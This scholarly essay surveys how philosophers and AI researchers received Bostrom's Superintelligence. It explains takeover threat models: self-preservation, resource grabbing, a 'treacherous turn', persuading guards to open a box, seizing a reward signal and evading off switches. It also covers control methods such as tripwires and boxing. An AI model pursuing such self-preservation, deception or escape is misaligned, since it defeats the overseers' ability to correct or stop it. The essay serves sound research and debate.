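# How academic philosophy received Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

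## What did Superintelligence argue, and what had philosophers written on the subject before it?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is a book of philosophy about what might happen if people built machines far more capable than themselves. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page dates its publication to 3 July 2014. Bostrom was then a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity as a whole. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He argued that the first superintelligent machine could easily cause human extinction, and that its makers would have to get its goals right before it became too strong to correct. Philosophers and AI researchers then reviewed and disputed that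 argument in academic journals.

Bostrom's argument is about what would follow if a superintelligent machine were built. He does not claim that a breakthrough is near. In the preface, he calls it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive within the century, and says that many of the book's points are probably wrong (pp. vii–viii of the first edition).

### From the first superintelligence to catastrophe

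Bostrom's argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which machines good enough at AI research improve their own design and so become better at making further improvements. He gives a simple equation for how fast their capability increases. If the process takes decades, several projects might advance more or less together and keep one another in check. If it takes days or months, the leading project may get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, explains the term in the review *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence* as a technological and material advantage sufficient for complete world domination.

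What a superintelligent machine would do depends on its goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (p. 107) holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Intelligence and goals can be pictured as two such axes, with a possible agent at every point. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. It could care about nothing except the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

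*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, defends the thesis more fully. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and keep its old goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Bostrom also discusses a case from the Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom replies that he may be, but that he could still plan flawlessly, and this ability is what makes a machine powerful.

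Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, accepts the orthogonality thesis for the sake of argument but admits some sympathy for the opposing view that, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover and act on them. Bostrom's 2012 article partly answers this by suggesting that an agent might lack whatever faculty a full grasp of moral truth requires. This shows that a clever machine with worthless goals is possible, but not how probable it is. To argue that such a machine is likely, Bostrom relies on the more practical point that simple goals are much easier to write in code than human flourishing or justice, so programmers in a hurry would tend to choose them (p. 107). One could accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject this guess about programmers.

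Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis (p. 109) to explain why an AI with a pointless goal could be dangerous. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom discusses five of these means. An agent has reason to preserve itself so that it can keep working for its goal, and to keep that goal because a later self with a different one would stop pursuing it. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any project. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one.

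Bostrom presents these as tendencies with exceptions. An agent among equals might not find expansion worthwhile, and an agent that needed partners might change its own goals to become trustworthy. The third premise therefore depends partly on the first, because the case for acquiring resources without limit is strongest for an agent with no serious rival. Once such an agent can build space probes that copy themselves, it can gather further resources with almost no effort, and even a goal confined to one small region would give it a reason to use resources from everywhere else for defences and computing power (pp. 113–114).

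Bostrom concludes on pages 115 and 116 that existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic ruin of humanity's prospects, is a plausible default outcome. "Default" here means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He argues that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, could easily have goals with no place for people, and would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. He adds that human bodies consist of usable atoms and that people depend on nearby resources to live. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise outline of the argument, words the conclusion to show that it also assumes an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility.

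### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's best-known example shows how the premises work together (p. 123). The owners of a factory give an AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. If it had no decisive advantage, the owners would switch it off. Orthogonality explains why the AI does not abandon its goal as it grows more intelligent. Convergence explains why it expands beyond the factory, since land, energy and the matter in human bodies would all help it make more paperclips, and people might try to interfere.

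Bostrom spends two pages on why the obvious fix, giving the machine a more modest goal, may not work (pp. 123–125). If the goal is at least one million paperclips, the machine keeps making them, because its senses or memory might deceive it and it can never be wholly certain that it has made enough. If the goal is exactly one million, it stops production but keeps counting and inspecting, and perhaps builds more computers to look for errors it has missed. The reasoning uses expected-utility theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome's value by its probability. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the machine puts its chance of having failed at *p*, then stopping has an expected value of 1 − *p*. One more check that raises the chance of success by a tiny amount *e* has an expected value of 1 − *p* + *e*, so checking is better than stopping however small *e* is.

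Continuing is the machine's better choice provided that it loses nothing it values by doing so. Bostrom states this condition in the 2012 article, and accepts in the book that a goal with a built-in penalty for large effects on the world might avoid the problem. A machine might also avoid it by stopping its search at the first plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, though that plan could be the one to convert the galaxy.

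Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might understand what its owners wanted and still have no reason to care (p. 121). For example, a machine with the final goal of making people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It could know that the programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, and their intentions are useful to it only as information. Bostrom calls this sort of outcome perverse instantiation.

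### Limiting the machine or shaping its goals

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the question of how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does not act against human interests. He argues that a solution must be in place before the machine gains its advantage, and he sorts the possible solutions into two groups.

Capability control limits what the machine can do (pp. 129–138). The simplest method is to confine it in a "box", with no robot arms or internet connection, inside a metal mesh in case it finds a way to send radio signals with its own circuitry. But somebody has to read the output for the machine to be useful, and a superintelligence might persuade or trick that person into letting it out. Another method is to set tripwires, which are automatic tests that shut the system down at the first sign of danger. For example, a fake network socket can serve as bait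 to detect whether the machine tries to go online when it should have no reason to. Bostrom points out that a tripwire's value depends on how the team reacts, and that impatient managers gain no safety if they switch the machine back on after a token change.

A stranger proposal is to reward the machine with secret number codes that its designers have made it value. They would hand over the codes one at a time. The first would give 99% of all the satisfaction the machine could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Suppose that rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code, and cooperation less than 1%. If losing one code means losing all the later ones, rebellion can yield at most 0.98 of the satisfaction still to come, while cooperation yields more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the machine cooperates, though by a thin margin. The scheme fails if the machine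 doubts that people will keep handing over codes, or if people cannot tell good work from bad.

A record of good conduct does not settle the matter either, since a machine might behave well only while it is weak. Bostrom calls this possibility the treacherous turn. The online reading guide *Superintelligence 20* summarizes Bostrom's view on page 185 as being that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point have to choose the machine's goals.

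That is the aim of the second family, motivation selection (pp. 138–143). The most direct method is to write down rules or goals, and Bostrom uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show the problem with it. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. But almost anything a machine does will slightly alter somebody's chance of harm, and the law doesn't specify how to weigh a large risk to a few against a small risk to many. A more modest option is to give the machine narrow goals, such as answering questions with as little other effect on the world as possible. Another is to enhance a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, hoping that those motives survive.

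### Value loading and indirect normativity

Value loading is the part of the control problem that concerns giving a machine the intended goals. Human values feel simple to the people who have them, much as seeing feels effortless although it takes billions of neurons, and Bostrom thinks it hopeless to write them all out in code (pp. 186–187). Waiting until the machine is intelligent enough to understand them would not work either, because by then it would have a reason to protect whatever goals it already had.

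Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward signal, does not solve the problem in Bostrom's view (pp. 188–189). Such a program gets better at estimating what leads to reward, but its final goal remains the reward, and a capable enough machine might seize control of the signal. Bostrom has more hope for value learning (pp. 192–193). Imagine a sealed envelope with a description of some values inside, and a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever the description contains. It does not know the contents, but it can form hypotheses from what it knows about people and give each a probability. It then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

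Σ P(*U*) × E[*U* | *a*],

where each *U* is one hypothesis about the values, P(*U*) is its probability, and E[*U* | *a*] is how well the action can be expected to turn out if that hypothesis is true. Such a machine has reason to find out more, and to avoid irreversible steps while it is unsure. Turning the planet into computers would be a bad bet if the letter might mention human welfare. The difficulty is to define the envelope. With a careless definition, the machine could replace the letter with an easier one.

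Even with a perfect method of loading goals, programmers would have to decide which goals to load. Bostrom proposes indirect normativity (p. 141), in which programmers specify a process for the machine to work out the right goals, rather than listing the goals themselves. His leading example is coherent extrapolated volition (discussed from p. 211), an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Thorn describes it, the machine would determine what our considered judgment would be if we were smarter, more knowledgeable and more the persons we wished we were. Programmers would not need a finished theory of human welfare, because the machine would do much of the philosophy, but they would still have to define precisely what counts as a smarter or better version of a person and load that definition into the machine.

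### What was in print before July 2014

The oldest part of the argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good asked what would follow from a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good already raises the control problem in the passage that Bostrom quotes (p. 5 of the 2016 paperback), where he calls this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

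Well before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2006) asked in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* what motivations designers should give a superintelligence and whether they should hurry or delay its development.

Among philosophers, though, the larger discussion used the term "singularity", an older name for a supposed point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the term, and Bostrom drops it on page 2 of the book. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Chalmers asked whether there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion and how people might come through one safely. A good part of the article concerned whether a human mind uploaded to a computer would be conscious,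 and whether it would be the same person. In 2012 the journal published a double-issue symposium in which philosophers and scientists assessed Chalmers's reasoning. One contributor, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, asked how people might keep a superintelligent machine confined.

In the same year, Amnon Eden and three co-editors published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, a volume on whether predictions of a singularity should be believed at all. In it, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued that belief in the singularity was a matter of faith.

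In his 2012 article, Bostrom asked a narrower question about how intelligence relates to motivation and what one can predict about a superintelligent agent without knowing its final goals. He answered with the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, in nearly the same words as the book's seventh chapter. Two of the book's central theses had therefore been in a philosophy journal for two years when the book came out. The article also included the paperclip example and the warning that a machine's cooperative behaviour could change abruptly once destroying humanity served its goal better. It did not survey remedies. Value loading, which takes up a whole chapter of the book, appears in a single footnote that refers to preliminary notes by Yudkowsky and the researcher Daniel Dewey.

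## How did academic journals review the book?

*Minds and Machines*, which had published Bostrom's 2012 article, reviewed the book in June 2015. *Philosophy* and *Futures* also reviewed it that year. All three reviewers were largely favourable, though each questioned something different. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was much more critical in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and his objections drew a detailed reply.

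### Evidence, values and policy

Thorn reviewed the book in *Minds and Machines*. He thought it well suited to readers trained in philosophy, and he and a colleague planned to teach a course from it, one chapter a week. He accepted Bostrom's main thesis, which he stated as there being credible reasons to believe that AI poses a significant risk to humanity's future. His objection concerned what a superintelligent machine would believe, since a machine with good goals and a sound way of making decisions could still do great harm if it was badly wrong about the world.

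Bostrom assumes a Bayesian machine, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its "priors") and revises them as evidence arrives. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is the new evidence, the revised probability is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Bostrom is fairly relaxed about the choice of priors because, under certain formal conditions, machines with somewhat different priors will reach the same conclusions given enough varied evidence. Thorn points out that the rule takes *E* as given, so somebody must first decide what the machine may treat as evident. Suppose a camera shows a person nodding. The machine could treat it as evident that the person agreed, or only that the camera recorded a certain pattern of light. If it treats the agreement as evident and is wrong, the rule makes it certain of something false, and no later evidence can lower that probability from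 1.

Thorn adds, as a point he did not find in the book, that a machine will need sound standards of evidence if programmers want it to work out the correct decision theory for itself by indirect normativity. He calls his objection a quibble. It does not weaken Bostrom's warning, since it adds another unsolved problem that programmers would have to solve.

Sheldon Richmond, in *Philosophy*, reads the book as exposing a failure of moral philosophy. Philosophers have not agreed on which values are ultimate, how people acquire values or whether values are real, so they have nothing settled to teach a machine. Richmond sees coherent extrapolated volition as Bostrom's cautious attempt to make up for this. But if Plato was right that knowledge brings virtue, Richmond says, Bostrom's warning fails, because a machine that knew enough would also be good. This directly contradicts the orthogonality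 thesis. Richmond's emphasis on disagreement leaves out much of the problem, because even if all philosophers accepted the same moral theory, programmers would still not know how to make it a machine's final goal.

In *Futures*, Brundage (2015) calls the book by far the best work on long-term AI risk to date. He writes that earlier discussion was mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and that Bostrom is clearer and more rigorous. Brundage also defends him against newspaper columnists who had dismissed the worry by pointing to the limits of current AI. Bostrom claims that keeping highly intelligent systems safe may be hard enough to justify research now, even if such systems are decades away.

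In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage is less impressed by Bostrom's policy advice. Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Brundage finds the principle hard to disagree with but not much help, because Bostrom says little about which technologies belong in which group or how anyone could change their pace. Bostrom also wants AI projects to collaborate, but he doesn't explain how to bring that about among companies in a competitive market, for example by getting them to invest in one another.

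Brundage also doesn't think Bostrom has settled how fast a takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, would be. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. On this view there is no one place to improve intelligence, and Hanson cannot see how a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that AI research may one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The same wall may limit human intelligence, and could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Brundage also cites Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book and doubted a specific step in Bostrom's account of takeoff. Brundage still concludes that an intelligence explosion is likely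 enough to deserve serious research, but he hesitates to call the problem the "essential task of our age", as Bostrom does.

### The takeoff equation

Bostrom models takeoff with a simple equation (p. 65):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

*I* is the machine's intelligence and *t* is time. Optimization power, *O*, is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance, *R*, is how hard the machine is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to increase once AI reaches human level, at first because the AI attracts investment. Later the machine may do most of the work of improving itself, and he calls the point where this begins the crossover.

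Suppose that effort is proportional to intelligence, so that *O* = *aI*, and that difficulty stays at a constant *k*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*k*)*I*, which gives *I*(*t*) = *I*₀e^(*at*/*k*).

This is exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles in each equal period of time. Now suppose that difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *bI*. The two *I*s cancel, leaving

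d*I*/d*t* = *a*/*b*, which gives *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ + (*a*/*b*)*t*.

The machine now gains the same amount every year. If two machines start at 1 and both initially improve at about 0.69 units a year, the one facing constant difficulty doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years, while the one facing proportionally rising difficulty reaches only about 8.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through both cases and finds that adding a constant amount of outside help from human researchers does not change the long-run result. He also gives a reason to expect rising difficulty: a machine may use up the easy improvements and then have to search longer for each new one. His claim that Bostrom does not mention this possibility is not quite right, since Bostrom writes on page 76 that recalcitrance would stop being constant as the machine approached the physical limits of information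 processing, "if not sooner".

If difficulty grows as *I* to the power *s*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I* to the power 1 − *s*. When *s* is one half, intelligence grows roughly with the square of time. When *s* is below zero, improvements get easier as the machine gets smarter, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers these curves and treats such an infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then. The equation does not determine *s*, so the case for a fast takeoff has to come from evidence about how hard AI is to improve and how much effort will go into it.

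In her notes for the reading group, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace compared funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around the early 1980s, with several measures of progress in the technology. She found surprisingly little relationship between them, and some of the progress curves were nearly straight lines. This was a single example that she had not looked into further, but it suggests that attention and money may speed up a technology less than Bostrom supposes.

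Grace also used Google to show how far an ordinary project is from the crossover, the point where a project drives most of its own improvement. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small would take a long time to matter. She thought the most doubtful step in Bostrom's argument was the earlier one, where rising effort has to bring a project to the crossover.

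### Is intelligence one quantity?

Davis's critique goes further than these doubts about speed. Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, begins *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* by praising Bostrom's first three chapters, on the history of AI and the possible routes to superintelligence, as the "best survey of this material that I have seen". But he finds serious flaws in the rest of the book, which discusses dangers and strategies. *Artificial Intelligence* published the critique in volume 220 in 2015.

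Rob Bensinger replied to Davis on 6 February 2015 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he calls the critique one of the more substantive he has seen, but says that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims. According to Bensinger, Bostrom never says that building a generally intelligent machine is easy, that intelligence can be infinite or that it can make a machine omnipotent. Bensinger points out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. His objection is fair on omnipotence but less fair on infinity, because Davis says in a footnote that he means a quantity limited only by such things as the finite size of the universe.

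Davis first objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity. People can measure processing speed, memory and brain size, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence in general. Davis expects Bostrom to answer that this is a simplification, but he argues that Bostrom's argument depends on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick move from human to superhuman intelligence.

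Bensinger gives the answer that Davis expected. Bostrom offers his equations "for illustration only" and says on page 273 that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead. Bensinger prefers a version of the argument from Chalmers that leaves out "intelligence". On this version, if people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build still better programmers. If programming ability goes along with various kinds of reasoning ability, those abilities will increase too.

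Davis seems to be right about the use of the takeoff equation as evidence, because Bostrom gives *I* no unit. Without a unit, the difference between exponential and linear growth may be only a choice of scale. If a machine's intelligence doubles every year, for example, the logarithm of its intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The shape of the curve is meaningful only if *I* stands for something that people can measure independently.

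Programming ability is easier to measure, so Chalmers's version is an improvement. But it implies a fast takeoff only if programming ability does not become so hard to improve that progress stalls, and if the abilities that would make a machine dangerous, such as strategy and persuasion, improve along with it. Bensinger lists both conditions among the questions on which the case depends. Davis's objection counts against any confident forecast from the equation, but it does not show that a fast takeoff is impossible. Measurement also remains difficult. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that recent modellers have often used AI's computational efficiency in place of its intelligence, and that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

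### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Davis also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He says a superintelligence might compare to people as a person does to a mouse, or as an elephant does to a mouse. He also gives little weight to speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things in ten times the time.

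Bensinger thinks that saving time is what matters. Bostrom estimates that it is physically possible for a machine to think at least a million times faster than the human brain, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. Bensinger calculates that at that speed a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. He asks the reader to imagine sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the present-day technology they wanted. That person could conceivably come to dominate the world of that time.

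That is a good answer to the claim that speed only saves time, at least for work that is mostly thinking. It is weaker where progress depends on events outside the machine. Bensinger himself gives the example of a discovery that requires a huge particle accelerator, which somebody would have to build first. The machine's advantage would then be smaller, and people would have more time to respond.

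Bensinger says that the possible advantages of machines have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains, so animals are a poor guide. This greatly weakens Davis's comparison of elephants and mice. It is also a reason to be cautious about Bensinger's own comparison of humans and chimpanzees, which shows that a large gap in ability can bring dominance but is little evidence of whether machines will open up such a gap. Davis's narrower point, that a gain in intelligence need not bring a proportionate gain in power, still stands. Bostrom can accept it, because his argument requires only that the gain be large enough.

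### Is ethics one of the easier problems?

Davis thinks Bostrom has it backwards when he treats intelligence as more or less easy to achieve and ethics as very hard. Bostrom compares human values with vision, and Davis objects that vision is itself a central problem of AI, one that Bostrom already assumes somebody will solve. Davis thinks understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in the field. A machine would need that understanding to follow stories, and also to manipulate people as well as Bostrom fears, since one that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage. Davis asks what the technical difficulty would be in getting a machine that understands human morality to follow it.

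Bensinger replies that a machine could understand human morality without being motivated by it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He adds that programmers may not have to solve every problem in AI before building a machine that can improve itself. For example, they could let a capable machine that cannot see work out how to do so, and then check its results. Checking its progress in ethics would be harder, because people disagree more about the answers and a machine with a poor grasp of ethics may be just as powerful.

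Studies of language models have since given some support to both sides. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models could identify the action that best expressed a given value about 89% of the time. Across ten models, however, the values professed in a questionnaire correlated only weakly with those shown in practical choices, at about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for people. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that one small model took an action it had itself judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Three of the five models tested showed no detectable gap between judgment and action, and the difference depended on how developers had trained the models after the initial stage.

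So Davis seems to have been right that machines would come to understand ordinary morality without a special breakthrough in ethics. But he also inferred that machines that understood morality would obey it, and that does not follow. Developers may be able to train machines to obey, but they have to do that training and then check whether it worked.

### The admirable dead and the off switch

Davis suggests a way to give a machine a minimum of ethics. Its makers would choose some admirable people who have died, and tell it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would learn their views from their biographies. They have to be dead because the machine might manipulate the preferences of living people. Davis thinks this would be enough to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, but he does not offer it as a guide to everyday decisions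 or as a contribution to moral philosophy.

Davis prefers this to Bostrom's proposal that the machine look for a better morality than ours, because such a machine might conclude that humanity deserved to be replaced. He would feel safer with one that followed the morality of 2014, or even that of 1700.

Bensinger finds Davis's idea interesting and notes that Bostrom accepts a more general version of it, in which the machine's values depend on something fixed at a particular time. But he thinks it would be hard to carry out. Taking Gandhi as an example, he says that programmers who tried this before they had a capable machine would have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they waited for a capable machine to work out the definitions, they would already need some safeguard to make it cooperate. Davis admits that his method requires an AI with very powerful understanding,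 but adds that the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions. Davis's proposal is perhaps best seen as an answer to the question of which values to load. It is cautious and has some merit, but it doesn't explain how to give the machine the goal of following the instruction.

Davis thinks an off switch is "very easily done". Engineers could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a certain signal. They could probably hide the details from the robot. He would also leave the electricity grid and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well.

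Bensinger says little about shutdown buttons, except that they would have to be combined with solutions to two other problems. One is corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. The other is keeping the machine's safeguards stable while it rewrites itself. Davis is surely right that a shutdown button is easy to build into a single robot, but it is less useful against a program that has copied itself to other computers, or one that gives nobody a reason to press the button until it is too late. Davis grants that something can always go wrong, and he does not object to rules that would halt research far short of human-level AI. He rejects Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence is coming anyway and that people must therefore find a way to give it good morals.

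### From possible to likely

Davis remarks that Bostrom gives no probability of disaster, although his tone suggests at least 50%. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, gives this point much more weight in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long review for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence is possible and might follow quite soon after human-level AI. But he complains that Bostrom shows only that doom is possible and then writes as though it were likely.

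Goertzel directs this complaint at the orthogonality thesis. He argues that we can learn little about the minds people will actually build from what is possible "in principle", because engineers will design and teach those minds rather than draw them at random from all possible ones. He also thinks many of the dangers are specific to machines that maximise a reward or some other fixed measure of success. A machine that absorbed human values through long interaction with people might not have the same faults, though Goertzel accepts that it could learn the wrong lessons. His objection does not refute Bostrom's warning about machines that do pursue fixed goals, but the likelihood of the danger also depends on how likely developers are to build them.

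## Does a machine need a mind to be dangerous, and can testing show that it is safe?

Goertzel doubted that developers would build the single-minded machines that Bostrom feared. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that computers have no minds at all. He reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, together with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. Searle concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up to kill people "all by themselves".

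### Searle's argument

Searle had been famous since 1980 for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, he follows the instructions, and his answers convince them that he knows the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's conclusion that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program, no computer comes to understand it merely by running the program, because the computer has nothing that the man lacks.

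Searle's review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", relied mainly on a different argument, about what computing is. Ned O'Gorman, a scholar of communication, explains the distinction behind it in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them, so Searle calls them observer independent. Money and marriage are observer relative, because they exist only through people's attitudes. Searle holds that a machine's computing is observer relative too. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really takes place in that person's mind. In a pocket calculator there are only changes of electrical state, which count as addition because a conscious being can interpret them that way. Searle had made similar arguments before. As Preston explains in a paper on the argument, Searle starts from the definition of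 computation in terms of 0s and 1s, and points out that somebody has to assign these values, because being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property.

Searle infers that a computer literally has no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. He accepts that only behaviour matters when a machine flies a plane or plays chess, but he argues that malice requires real motives, which a machine without consciousness cannot have. He can easily imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but thinks it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so from their own beliefs and desires.

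Searle does not rule out a conscious machine, but he says an artificial brain would have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, which a simulation would not do. He compares it to an artificial heart, which works because it pumps blood as a real heart does, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. He leaves open whether some material other than living tissue could duplicate the brain's power. O'Gorman thinks the heart is a less clear case than Searle supposes, because an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. It may pump well but not skip a beat in a moment of terror. For O'Gorman, likeness to the original is a matter of degree, and computers already behave in ways that people recognise as intelligent.

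McGinn (2014), another philosopher of mind, wrote to the magazine to commend Searle's review for exposing confusions in how people talk about information and computation. His letter did not mention superintelligence. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) called Searle's point about computation a semantic quibble, since it would hardly matter what we called a machine if it were there arguing with us about whether it was intelligent.

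### Whether the danger depends on malice

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Searle before the issue's cover date. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) argues that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in how it behaves. Self-driving cars can kill people, which is why Google put so much effort into making them safe. Computers that ran the whole world economy and kept everybody constant company would be far more dangerous. Hibbard lists several ways for this to go wrong without malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, or tamper with the source of approval for its actions, for example by modifying the people who give it. Competing groups might also be too hurried to take care.

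Searle's own premises support this reply. He says that the changes of electrical state in a machine are observer independent, and that only their description as computing depends on us. Those electrical changes move a robot's arm or send a payment, and they would do so even if nobody were left to interpret them.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants for the sake of argument that computers have no inner experience. He notes that Searle has admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle reproduce all of a human brain's outward behaviour. Such a copy would need something inside it that functioned as desires. Häggström calls these things "z-desires", after the philosophers' zombie, a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. If the human original can form a desire to wipe out humanity, the copy can form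 the matching z-desire.

Häggström's second example is chess programs, which adjust how they evaluate positions by playing many fast games against themselves. A program may come to rate positions with both rooks on the c-file highly, and so tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. The opponent is just as likely to lose whether this is a desire or a z-desire. Häggström sees no reason why a machine built to make paperclips could not develop a z-desire to remove the people in its way.

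Chalmers had already set the objection aside in his 2010 article on the singularity. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), he proposes to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, and says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The contributor who quotes him complains that Searle generalises to all computers from a comparison of human thought with a spell-checker. The obvious differences between the two are weak evidence about whether a much more complex program could think.

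Bostrom's argument requires a machine that compares possible actions by their expected results and picks the one that best serves some goal, as a chess program does within the game. The machine need not be malicious. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a machine like the AI in the paperclip factory, which destroys people, "does not hate you, nor does it love you". Searle's argument, even if sound, would show only that "goal" is a loose word for what guides the machine.

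The philosopher Vincent Müller raises a better question in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a volume he edited. He complains that Bostrom dismisses consciousness and the mind's grasp of meaning in a footnote, and asks whether an agent that cannot feel pleasure and pain can have goals, as opposed to a technical "utility function". A utility function would be enough for Bostrom's purposes, since it can guide a machine's actions even if the machine feels nothing. But Müller also suggests that a superintelligence might have no goals at all, or might not be an individual agent. The instrumental convergence thesis would not apply then, because it concerns agents that pursue goals. The machine might still be dangerous, but the danger would need a different explanation.

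Selmer Bringsjord had called belief in the singularity a matter of faith in 2012, but in the autumn 2015 issue of the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers he published a refutation of Searle's remarks on Bostrom's and Floridi's books. Pietarinen (2016) took Searle's side in *What your computer still can't know*, presented at a conference on social robots in Aarhus. He argues that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot compute information of any consequence unless somebody observes the output, because information belongs to signs, and signs are tied to minds that interpret them. That would help Searle against Floridi, whose book is about information, but it helps him less against Bostrom, because a machine's output can do damage before anyone has interpreted it.

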